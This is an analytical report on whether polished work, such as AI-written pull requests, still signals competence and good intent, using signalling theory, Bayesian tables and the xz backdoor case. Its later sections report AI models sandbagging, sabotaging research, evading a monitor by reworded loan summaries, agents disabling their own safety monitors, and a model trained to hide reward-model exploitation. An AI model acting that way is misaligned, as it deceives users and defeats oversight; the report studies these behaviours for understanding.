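# Surface quality as evidence of trustworthy intent in machine-generated work

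## What reviewers used to infer from polished work

People who judge other people's work rarely have time to check all of it, so they also look for signs that it was made with care. An artifact is any finished piece of work submitted for judgement, such as a code change, a scientific paper, a job application or an AI model's answer. Its polish is the surface features that suggest care, such as tests, documentation, clean style, formatting and fluent prose. Reviewers have long taken polish as a sign that the author was careful and often, implicitly, that the author meant well. Anyone can now get polished work from an AI system with almost no effort.

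The change is easiest to see in software, where much of the reviewing happens in public. Joel Reymont wanted to debug programs in the OCaml language on a Mac, which means pausing a running program to look inside it. OCaml's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, did not supply the information this needs. Reymont sent the compiler's maintainers a 13,000-line pull request, a proposed change for them to review. "All tests pass, documentation and comments are in order," Reymont wrote on the OCaml forum, in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. In the same post, Reymont acknowledged writing none of the code. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of it over several days, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it and wrote roughly the last tenth. A maintainer rejected the change, citing copyright worries, a lack of reviewers and a poor fit with the project's practices, 21CTO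 reported in *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*.

In 2020, a maintainer who opened that pull request would have had good reason to think highly of its author. Hardly anyone could write 13,000 lines of working compiler code, with tests, without knowing compilers well and spending months on the job. Someone who had spent months on it would probably still be around to fix it later. Today the same maintainer can infer only that somebody wanted a debugger and could spend a few days on it. Reymont was open about not being a compiler developer and seems to have meant well, but the maintainers couldn't have learned either fact from the tests and comments. They also couldn't tell where the design came from. One forum member who was working on a similar project thought the work was largely a copy of OxCaml, the trading firm Jane Street's version of the language.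 Reymont replied with a comparison by an AI, which found substantial differences between the two.

### How a pull request works

Programmers keep a shared project in a repository, which stores its files and the history of every change. Strangers cannot change the repository directly. On GitHub, a site that hosts many such projects, a stranger edits a personal copy and then opens a pull request, which asks the project to adopt the edits. The person who decides is usually called a maintainer, though researchers also use "integrator" or "project manager". The maintainer can merge the edits into the project, refuse them, ask for more work, or not respond.

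Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, drew on 139 papers to describe the usual sequence of a code review. An author packages the changed code with a description. Other developers compare it with the previous version, write comments, and debate unclear points with the author or each other. They then accept the change, reject it, or send it back, which restarts the cycle. The work is mostly manual, and by Davila and Nunes's definition, reviewers look for defects without running the program.

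Much of what helps reviewers is polish, such as tests, documentation and style. Tests are small programs that run the new code on known inputs and report wrong results, and many projects run them automatically on every pull request. Documentation explains what the code is for and how to use it. Style covers naming, layout and the project's conventions, which matter a good deal to the next person who reads the code but usually don't affect how it runs.

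### Why reviewers take shortcuts

Passing tests show that the code handles the cases somebody thought to test. To check more than that, a reviewer has to understand the problem, trace what the change does in unusual situations and look for effects elsewhere in the project. At the limit, this means redoing the work. Few reviewers go that far. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they verify complicated logic in a change by a human author. Trusting the author's reasoning was one of the methods for 52.6% of them, while 11.1% said they rewrote some of the logic themselves.

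Reviewers were short of time well before AI. *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, a 2014 survey by Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, found that reviewers' availability affected how long a decision took more than anything else did. For many of the maintainers who responded, handling contributions was not their main job. The problem was worst for popular projects such as Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, which was receiving about seven new pull requests a day.

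A reviewer's effort can also be wasted. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch developer ezyang describes the worst case as one where a reviewer puts in the effort and the contributor never comes back. Maintainers take this risk whenever they review a stranger's work, and they have to decide whether to take it before they know much about the code. They can see a description and a folder of tests within a minute, which makes these an attractive basis for the decision.

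### The cues that reviewers relied on

The 2014 survey is a good source on reviewers' old habits. Gousios and colleagues selected 3,400 GitHub projects that had received at least one pull request in every week of 2013, and wrote to the people who merged the most pull requests. After a pilot with 21 respondents, they collected 749 answers, about a third from people who had heard about the survey from others. These were busy projects, so the results may not hold for the typical small project.

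Maintainers' top reason for accepting a change was its quality. When the researchers asked how they recognised quality, many of the answers concerned things a reader can see quickly, such as consistency with the project's style, good documentation and the mere presence of tests. One respondent inferred effort from polish, reasoning that people who describe their change clearly have "usually put more time and thought into their submission".

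The contributor's track record ranked low as a reason for accepting a request, though it could move the request up the queue. Another respondent wrote, "If I know the person, they get high priority. Sorry, strangers."

Maintainers' behaviour looks somewhat different from what they reported. In *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (2014), Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb analysed 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 projects. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how each feature relates to the odds of acceptance when the others are held fixed.

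| Feature of the pull request | Change in the odds of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Submitter follows the deciding manager on GitHub | +187% |
| Submitter already has the right to change the project's code | +64% |
| More past activity in the project (one standard deviation) | +36% |
| Includes tests | +17% |
| More lines changed (one standard deviation) | −26% |
| More comments in the discussion (one standard deviation) | −55% |

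Odds exaggerate these differences a little. Projects accepted 72% of the pull requests in the sample. A request with that average chance would rise to about 75% if it included tests, and to about 88% if its submitter followed the manager. Polish helped, but acquaintance was associated with a much larger difference. Maintainers may have relied on familiarity more than they noticed or cared to admit, or regular contributors may have sent better work. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since some submitters may have started following a manager after a successful merge.

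An earlier repository study by Gousios and other co-authors had found that including tests made little difference to acceptance, which is hard to reconcile with what the 749 maintainers said. The researchers suspected that the discrepancy came from how they had measured tests. The safest reading is that tests were a welcome sign with a modest effect.

Tests were also fairly scarce. Tsay and colleagues found them in only 15% of the pull requests, a conservative count because it relied on finding the word "test" in a file's name or folder. They also cite earlier research in which submitters added tests to draw attention to the value of a contribution, and developers kept their code clean because they knew others would look at it. People polished their work for an audience long before they could have a machine do it, but they had to do the polishing themselves.

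This research documents which cues reviewers used, but not whether those cues led them to the right decisions, a question Tsay and colleagues left to future work. It also contains very little about intent. The closest is a remark in the earlier research that readers of a project's history draw conclusions about a developer's "intention and competence". Intention there most likely means what the developer was trying to do with the change, which is much narrower than whether the developer could be trusted.

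### From polish to good intent, premise by premise

The step to good intent was thus something reviewers took for granted more than something anyone tested. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Polish takes effort.
2. That effort comes more easily to people who are competent and committed.
3. People who are competent and committed usually mean well.
4. So polish is evidence of good intent.

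Each premise describes a tendency, and the conclusion needs all three. The first two let reviewers infer something about the author from the work. A regular contributor already knew how the project arranged its tests and what the code was supposed to do. A newcomer had to learn both first, and many would have given up, so the tests were evidence of who had written them. The formal theory of signals explains why such differences in effort matter. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the effort was evidence of commitment.

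AI removes the first premise almost entirely. A coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a project's code, runs commands and can open pull requests, will also write the tests and the description. *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026) calls the old level of effort "a natural gating mechanism", and figures from DataFusion suggest what happens when that effort is no longer required. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

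The second premise fails too, because an agent's tests look much the same whoever asked for them. Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, describes receiving three pull requests in one day for the same DataFusion problem, all of them raw AI output, and having to work out whether any human had checked them. Saucer's impression is that most such requests come from people with very little experience. Some differences between contributors remain, though. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, finds that many newcomers now send long descriptions and plenty of tests but say little about the problem they are solving, which someone who actually uses the software could presumably explain easily.

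A polished change may well be a good one, but reviewers can no longer draw the same conclusion from it about the person who submitted it. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal emulator SwiftTerm, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests the project receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, published in November 2026, he reports that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to mostly landing in the right area.

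Reviewers' own accounts suggest that they have adjusted. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, compared with 23.8% for AI-written ones. Being able to reason through the critical cases themselves was chosen by 28.5% for human-written changes and 55.2% for AI-written ones.

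That adjustment depends on knowing who or what made an artifact and by what process, and reviewers mostly have to guess. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as low-quality AI output. The sample leaves out whatever maintainers failed to spot, and some flags rested on little more than a feeling that the work looked like AI, so the figure is weak evidence about AI-assisted contributions in general.

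The third premise was always the weakest, and AI has hardly affected it. It seemed safe because very few contributors, clumsy or skilled, set out to harm a project. Saucer suspects that the inexperienced people sending unchecked AI output are trying to help. If nearly everyone means well, learning that somebody is competent barely changes the estimate of their intentions. Commitment is also ambiguous, since a person can be committed to something other than the project. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, points out that recruiters look at GitHub profiles, which gives people a reason to make many contributions to software they neither use nor care about. Such contributors don't want to do damage, but they have no particular reason to stay and repair any they cause.

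Polished work is least reliable as evidence of good intent when the contributor is one of the rare people who mean harm. An attacker who wants to get something harmful past a reviewer has every reason to write clean code, add tests and be patient. The backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, came from a contributor who had spent about two years doing useful work and had become a maintainer. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, groups it with Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through packages of JavaScript code, because in both cases the malicious releases came from accounts that the projects already trusted. The worm got in through stolen credentials, so it is evidence about the security of accounts more than about the character of their owners. In the xz case, the attacker was the account's own holder,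 who showed every sign of competence and commitment that a reviewer in 2020 would have looked for.

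## Why a costly sign carries information and a free one does not

Polished work used to suggest a careful author because tests and documentation took less effort for people who knew the project than for people who didn't. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such a difference lets an outsider tell two kinds of people apart. He studied hiring, where an employer must decide about a stranger before seeing any of their work. A maintainer who receives a newcomer's pull request is in a similar position.

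### Spence's model

Spence's main example has two groups of applicants, a weaker group worth 1 each to the employer and a stronger group worth 2 each. The employer can't see which group an applicant belongs to, but can see how much education the applicant has, written *y*. Counting time and unpleasantness as well as fees, that education costs a weak applicant *y* and a strong applicant *y*/2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, so the employer can use it only as a clue to an applicant's group.

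Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least a certain level of education, *y\**, is strong and that everyone else is weak. The employer therefore pays 2 to people at or above *y\** and 1 to people below it. Since any education below or beyond *y\** adds cost without raising the wage, every applicant chooses either none or exactly *y\**.

A weak applicant can have a wage of 1 for free, or a wage of 2 at a cost of *y\**. Staying uneducated is the better deal if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means that *y\** is more than 1. A strong applicant pays only *y\**/2 for the higher wage, and so gets the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means that *y\** is less than 2. Only the strong applicants get educated, then, whenever

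1 < *y\** < 2.

If *y\** is 1.5, a weak applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, while a strong one spends 0.75 for the same gain. The employer's belief turns out to be correct, and hiring more people gives no reason to revise it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two groups behave differently and nobody has a reason to change what they do or believe. Weak applicants would like the employer to think they are strong, but they forgo the education because it would cost them more than the extra wage, not because they are honest.

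This kind of information can be expensive. Raising *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 makes strong applicants pay more but doesn't improve the employer's sorting. If the two groups are equally large, even strong applicants would do better without the signal, because everyone would then earn the average of 1.5.

The same people can also end up behaving alike, which economists call pooling. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are weak, so that the average applicant is worth 1.8. The employer pays 1.8 to anyone with the required education and treats anyone without it as weak. As long as the requirement costs a weak applicant less than 0.8, everybody meets it. The employer then knows no more about any applicant than before reading the application, and yet nobody can afford to drop the education, because the employer would take them for weak. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist indefinitely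 while conveying no information. (There is another kind of pooling, in which the bar is so high that nobody bothers.)

Pooling of the first kind can happen even if education costs everyone the same, but separation requires it to cost capable people less, an assumption Spence called "critical". If a unit of education costs weak applicants *a*₁ and strong applicants *a*₂, the employer can separate them only with a requirement between 1/*a*₁ and 1/*a*₂. With costs of 1 and 1/2, that range is 1 to 2. If a new tool cuts both costs to a tenth, the range becomes 10 to 20, and the employer can still tell applicants apart by requiring ten times as much education. If the tool makes the two costs equal, no requirement can separate them.

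Asking for ten times as much is rarely practical, however, because reviewers don't want a pull request with ten times the documentation. Spence describes a related case in which education comes only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit is too little to deter weak applicants, and three are too many to be worthwhile for strong ones, so education fails as a signal even though its cost still differs between the two groups.

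### Signals, indices and cues

Biologists have a version of the employer's problem, since a peahen can't inspect a peacock's health directly. Their vocabulary helps to sort the different reasons why a visible feature might be informative. A signal, as this report uses the word, informs because it costs some senders more than others. An index informs because nobody without the quality can produce it. Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, gives the example of lifting a 200-pound weight, which a weak person can't do however much they want to look strong. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, put the contrast as one between signals that are too costly to fake and signals that are impossible to fake. (Spence used "index" differently, for attributes such as age that applicants can't change.)

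A cue is looser than either. It goes along with the quality, but nobody produces it to inform anyone. Mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide in human breath, which people would give off even if there were no mosquitoes.

A program's speed is close to an index when reviewers measure it on their own machines, because a slow program can't easily finish early. Polish was partly a cue of care, because many developers wrote tests for their own use, and partly a signal, because others wrote them knowing that maintainers would notice. It was never an index, because nothing physically stopped a careless person from writing documentation in 2014.

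Cues tend to become exaggerated once others rely on them. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) models what happens when animals start to choose mates by a trait that already varies with quality, such as the length of a bird's tail. As soon as there is any net benefit in exaggerating the trait, it evolves into a signal, and from then on it stays honest only because faking it is too costly. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, describes the same problem in management. Once contributors learn that maintainers like tests, the correlation between tests and care will last only if something sustains it.

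### How far polish should move a reviewer

In Spence's model, a signal separates groups completely or not at all, but most real features separate them only partially. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, fitted a model in Spence's tradition to online job applications from before language models and estimated a correlation of 0.55 between the signal and ability. A reviewer needs a way to calculate how much evidence such an imperfect feature provides.

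The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a feature appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the people who submit pull requests are careful, so the odds that a submitter is careful are 4 to 1. If 90% of careful work is polished and 20% of careless work is, polish has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 1, so a polished pull request has about a 95% chance of coming from a careful person.

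In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pull requests, careful people submitted 800, and 720 of those are polished. Careless people submitted the other 200, and 40 of those are polished. So 720 of the 760 polished pull requests come from careful people. Lack of polish is a bad sign, because 160 of the 240 unpolished pull requests come from careless people.

The table shows what happens to these figures as AI changes who polishes and who submits.

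| Situation | Share of submitters who are careful | Polish on careful / careless work | Likelihood ratio | Chance of care if polished | Chance of care if unpolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 90% / 20% | 4.5 | 95% | 33% |
| AI polishes careless work too | 80% | 90% / 90% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Careless submitters also multiply | 40% | 90% / 90% | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Careful people also polish less | 40% | 70% / 95% | 0.74 | 33% | 80% |

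The probability that polished work is careful drops from 95% to 80% because polish no longer carries information. Polish is now equally common on careful and careless work, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it leaves the reviewer at the 80% they could have guessed before opening the pull request. Contributors are no worse than they were, and most polished work is still careful, but the reviewer now needs another way to identify the fifth that isn't.

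The further drop to 40% comes from a change in who submits. When a pull request takes minutes, people who would never have spent a week on one start submitting. If the 800 careful submissions stay and the careless ones grow from 200 to 1,200, the careful share falls to 40%. Even if polish were as informative as before, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, a polished pull request from the new pool would have a 75% chance of being careful work, down from 95%.

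Donath describes the same process in butterflies. Some poisonous species have bright wings that warn birds off, and some edible species copy them. A few mimics do little harm, because a bright butterfly is still probably poisonous. If the mimics multiply, a bright butterfly is more likely to be edible, and eventually the colours protect neither the mimics nor the poisonous species, even though the poisonous species haven't changed.

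In the last row, the effect of polish has reversed, and it is now evidence against care. Its likelihood ratio is below 1, so it lowers the chance of care from 40% to 33%. This could happen if careful people stopped writing long descriptions that no longer proved anything, while careless people submitted whatever their coding agent produced by default. A reviewer would then do better to look for plain work. Only 150 pull requests in 1,000 would be plain, but four-fifths of those would be careful. Reversal is the most speculative of the three effects and probably the least stable, because careless people could ask their agents for plain work if reviewers began to favour it.

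All these figures assume that the reviewer knows the numbers have changed. A reviewer who doesn't will keep treating polished work as 95% likely to be careful when the true figure may be 40%. In Spence's model, employers correct such mistakes by seeing how their hires perform. Maintainers get this feedback more slowly, since a defect in a merged change may not show up for months, and they learn little about the people whose changes they rejected.

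### Whether cheap features can still inform

Spence's condition depends on the difference between two people's costs, not on how large those costs are. A feature could therefore become very easy to produce and still be informative, provided the tool helped careful people more than careless ones. This objection is correct in theory, and biologists have argued about a version of it for decades.

Many biologists used to accept the handicap principle, which holds that signals such as the peacock's tail are honest because they are wasteful. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that the cost honest signallers incur doesn't affect whether honesty is stable. That cost can be zero, or even negative, so that the signal benefits its sender however the receiver responds. Honesty lasts because a faker would lose more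 than it gained. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, add that costs needn't differ between honest and dishonest signallers if the honest ones have more to gain from a favourable response.

This describes the old situation in software better than saying that polish was hard to produce. People who knew a project well could already produce it fairly easily, and AI did its damage by making it easy for strangers too.

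Whether AI could widen the gap depends on who benefits from it most. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model a person who writes a pitch to an employer or investor. The quality of the pitch is the sum of the writer's expertise, their effort, random noise and, when AI is available, a boost that differs from person to person. If the boost is much larger for experts, AI increases the differences in quality between pitches and makes experts easier to identify. If experts and novices gain about equally, or novices gain a little more, readers make more mistakes. If AI harms experts' pitches badly enough, readers could again identify the experts, but by their poor pitches. Cowgill and colleagues suspect that this reversal is less likely than the opposite extreme, in which experts gain much more.

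If AI helps experts only slightly more than other people, a pitch still becomes weaker evidence of expertise. The boost people get from AI also varies for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as how much they have practised with the tool, and this variation adds noise. With the values that Cowgill and colleagues use to illustrate their model, the pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise before AI, but only a quarter afterwards if the boost is unrelated to expertise. The correlation between boost and expertise has to exceed about 0.44 before readers are better off than they were without AI.

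Such cases seem to exist. Cowgill and colleagues cite an informal demonstration in which the science communicator Cleo Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. About 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. Both did better with AI, but the artist, who could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history, gained more. However, this compares only two people, and results from job applications mostly point the other way. For example, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that, on the site Freelancer.com, an AI tool improved the weakest writers' cover letters most.

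People with high ability can fail to distinguish themselves by the quality of their work even if they can always produce it at lower cost. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models senders of high and low ability who can pay for AI help with a piece of work. High-ability senders can still produce any given quality for less, but low-ability senders save more by using AI and start using it at a lower level of quality. Over some range of quality, a low-ability sender with AI can therefore improve the work more cheaply than a high-ability sender without it. This means that work slightly better than everyone else's doesn't prove high ability. Work good enough to prove it may cost more than the recognition is worth, so high-ability senders may settle for the same quality as everyone else.

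Vaccari's model also yields a simple rule for what a signal is worth when only some of the low-ability senders fake it. They go on joining in until faking just breaks even. If *v* is what faking costs them and *Δ* is what they would gain if the receiver were certain of their ability, the chance that somebody who sends the signal really is able settles at

*v*/*Δ*.

Suppose, as before, that 80% of senders are able. If faking costs 95% of the possible gain, the signal is 95% reliable. As the cost falls towards 80% of the gain, reliability falls with it, until every low-ability sender is faking and the signal is no more reliable than the 80% base rate. Lowering the cost further makes no difference, because the signal already carries no information. This rule applies only while it is too costly for able senders to distinguish themselves in some other way.

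Stronger workers may respond to imitation by working harder, if the extra effort isn't too much for them. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. When weaker workers do this, stronger ones have to reach a higher standard to stand out, so unless AI is very cheap, the strongest work harder than they did before it existed. Similarly, in Biernaskie and colleagues' model, animals exaggerate a trait most when inferior rivals could nearly match it with little difficulty. But when AI output is almost free, standing out is no longer worthwhile. In settings such as education, where the submitted work has no value of its own, Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that workers who distinguish themselves from the others end up with no more than the weakest worker gets.

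## Quality and intent are separate questions

In Spence's model, the employer is unsure how productive an applicant will be but doesn't have to consider whether the applicant intends harm. The later models of pitches and freelance work also assume that senders differ in ability and that none of them wants to hurt the receiver. Maintainers can't assume that contributors mean no harm, and they can't infer intent from quality, because malicious and well-meaning people alike can write excellent or terrible changes.

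### Four sources of bad work

Suppose a maintainer discovers that a new feature lets users open other people's files. The author may not have known that the feature needed a permission check, or may have known but not looked closely at what they or their coding agent had written. They may have left the check out on purpose, to get at the files. Or the author may have wanted a secure feature, while the AI system that wrote it was pursuing a goal its users hadn't set, such as making the work look finished.

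A maintainer repairs a defect the same way whatever its cause, but what they should do next depends on the cause. An incompetent author needs an explanation, and a careless one needs a firm request to run the code before sending it. If the author was hostile, the maintainer should recheck everything else that person contributed. If the AI system was at fault, the work it did for other people also needs rechecking, however honest those people are.

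Before AI, polish was strongest as evidence of competence and weaker as evidence of care. Someone who had documented every function had probably read the code at least once, but they could still have missed the one case that mattered.

Attackers need competence and care as much as anyone, so screening for polish can only exclude those who lack the skill or patience to produce it. Screening is even less useful against an AI system with its own goal, because the system can produce tidy work whatever else it is doing.

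Intent matters because reviewers check only part of most changes, and it affects where the remaining faults are likely to be. A reviewer who could check everything could ignore intent, because a change with no faults is safe whoever sent it. A reviewer who examines 80% of a change has about an 80% chance of looking at the place where an honest author made a single random mistake. An attacker who can guess which parts the reviewer will skip can put the fault there, reducing that chance to zero. Passing the same tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the author might be hostile.

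Deliberate faults can also pass for honest mistakes. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with full records of a research project could barely tell sabotage from honest work. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble telling harmless AI models from ones that hide their abilities.

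### Patient and casual attackers

A reviewer can calculate a likelihood ratio for hostility just as for carelessness, but the ratio depends on the kind of attacker. In another invented example, well-meaning people polished 50% of their pull requests before AI and polish 90% now. A patient attacker, willing to spend months on the job, already polished 90% before AI. A casual attacker polished 10% before AI but can now polish 90%, like everyone else. In this example, one pull request in 1,000 is hostile.

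| Kind of attacker | Polish on hostile / well-meant work | Likelihood ratio for hostility | Chance of hostility if polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, before AI | 10% / 50% | 0.2 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Casual, with AI | 90% / 90% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Patient, before AI | 90% / 50% | 1.8 | about 1 in 556 |
| Patient, with AI | 90% / 90% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If all the attackers are casual, they send 10 of every 10,000 pull requests. Before AI, one of those 10 was polished, as were 4,995 requests from well-meaning people, so a polished request had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 for pull requests overall. With AI, nine of the 10 are polished, as are 8,991 from everyone else, so the chance for a polished request rises to 1 in 1,000. Polish is no longer evidence that a request is safe, although the attackers are no more skilled than before.

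Polish did not protect reviewers against patient attackers, so AI took no protection away. These attackers were more likely to polish their work than ordinary contributors were, so seeing polish should have almost doubled a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a patient attack. That chance was still only 1 in 556, too low for a sensible maintainer to treat good documentation as a warning. It is even lower with AI, because ordinary contributors now polish their work as often as patient attackers do.

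Most projects presumably face both patient and casual attackers. If the two kinds were equally common, then before AI 50 of every 100 attacks would have been polished, 45 from patient attackers and five from casual ones. Well-meaning people also polished half their work, so polish would not have helped distinguish hostile work from well-meant work. But the attacks that looked respectable would have come mostly from patient attackers. With AI, each group would produce 45 polished attacks of every 100.

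So trusting polished work used to offer some safety only to the extent that attackers were too lazy to polish theirs. The calculation also holds the number of attackers fixed, but there could be more of them when polish takes little effort, just as there are more careless contributors.

### XZ Utils

The attacker who put a backdoor into XZ Utils was extremely patient. Lasse Collin, who had helped design the compression format in the 2000s, was maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) relies mostly on the project's public mailing list to reconstruct what Collin could see.

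On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a patch that added a small settings file for text editors. A month later they sent a fix for a build problem, followed by more patches that look fine even in retrospect. By late April 2022, Collin had accepted four of them.

Complaints then came in under two other names. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that patches were taking too long, and "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Collin replied that health problems and other matters had left little capacity for the project, and that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change the project's code directly by the end of 2022 and was publishing releases by March 2023.

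The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the complainers' email addresses have never appeared anywhere else on the internet, so those complainers were probably invented to pressure Collin. Collin could in principle have looked up the addresses, but complaints from strangers with unfamiliar addresses are common in open-source software.

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined 1,020 commits (saved changes to a project) and 307 mailing-list messages. They found that Jia Tan had worked mainly on documentation and translations, and less on the program itself. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well, including some fairly complicated changes, and answered users' questions more actively than Collin did. Only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious, all from 2024.

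For more than two years, a reviewer who judged each contribution by its quality would have been right to accept nearly everything Jia Tan sent, but that quality had no bearing on what Jia Tan wanted. Przymus and Durieux think the range of Jia Tan's involvement might look unusual in hindsight but would have been hard to distinguish from a genuine volunteer's enthusiasm. Maintainers who treated every enthusiastic volunteer as a suspect would drive away people they need.

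Another contributor's intentions remain uncertain. In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen supplied a small speed improvement that the attack later relied on. Przymus and Durieux can't say whether it was a genuine contribution. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that the account returned in March 2024 to urge a Linux distribution to adopt the compromised version, which looks suspicious. But that evidence comes from what the person did nine months later, and the speed improvement would have looked the same from an innocent contributor.

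Code review didn't catch the backdoor. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time. The Linux distributions withdrew the affected versions while most were still in testing, and as far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody ever used the backdoor. Collin then had to go back through almost three years of Jia Tan's contributions, which an honest bug wouldn't have required.

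A single case can't show how common patient attackers are, and those who succeed may never be discovered. But this case suggests which parts of such an attack AI could make easier. Jia Tan used a grammar checker to find small corrections to make, and probably used machine translation to produce text in languages they didn't know. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make it easier to build credibility this way, which would be a problem for projects that rely on a contributor's track record once polish stops being useful evidence.

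### Whose intent, when a model writes the work

Jia Tan may have been one person or several, but whoever it was both wrote the work and had the purpose behind it. When somebody asks a model for a change, the purpose may be the requester's while the model writes the code. Reymont apparently wanted a debugger, but that explains little about why Claude wrote any particular line of it. A hostile person can get harmful code from a model that is only following the request. Sometimes neither the requester nor the model has bad intent. A model that has learned from a lot of code without permission checks may leave them out from habit, and the requester may not know enough to notice.

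For the requester, "intent" has its ordinary meaning. Whether a model can have any is a matter of dispute.

The usual case for attributing intent to AI systems starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this is the best way to predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program expects it to defend its queen, and could not work out its next move by tracing its calculations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this is a practical strategy that doesn't commit anyone to a view of what the system is really like. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if treating AI systems as agents is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining them, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. It also notes the objection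 that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded questions, which is hard to reconcile with settled beliefs and desires.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models can't have the intentions that give words their meaning, such as the intention that determines what an ambiguous expression refers to. Even if this is right, it may not matter much to a reviewer. A chess program doesn't mean anything by its moves, but it can still be trying to win in the sense that concerns its opponent.

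A more practical objection is that researchers read purpose into mere behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) finds that studies of AI "scheming" often describe models as having beliefs and desires when the findings don't justify it. In one of its examples, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that the models had "evaluation awareness". But recognising a test when asked is a much smaller achievement than realising, unprompted, that one is being tested.

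*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) draws on animal research to suggest a way to narrow the dispute. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. It is hard to tell the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's by watching it once, but the two should respond differently when circumstances change. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

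One example is a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would read the same whether the model was planning to conceal its reasons or had just acquired a habit of being harsher about some countries.

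To determine a model's intent, researchers would have to vary what it believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A reviewer with one finished artifact can't make that comparison, however carefully they read it. Developers can also struggle to determine intent. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company couldn't determine whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tending to evade oversight.

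Auditors can investigate much of a model's intent by studying its behaviour. They can check whether it pursues the same unrequested goal across many situations, and whether it hides this. The answers matter to users whether or not the model has intentions in a fuller sense.

### A model trained to conceal its aim

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers by imitating human ratings. Reward models have biases, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. In 2025 Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit these biases and keep quiet about it, so the right answers about the model's behavior were known in advance.

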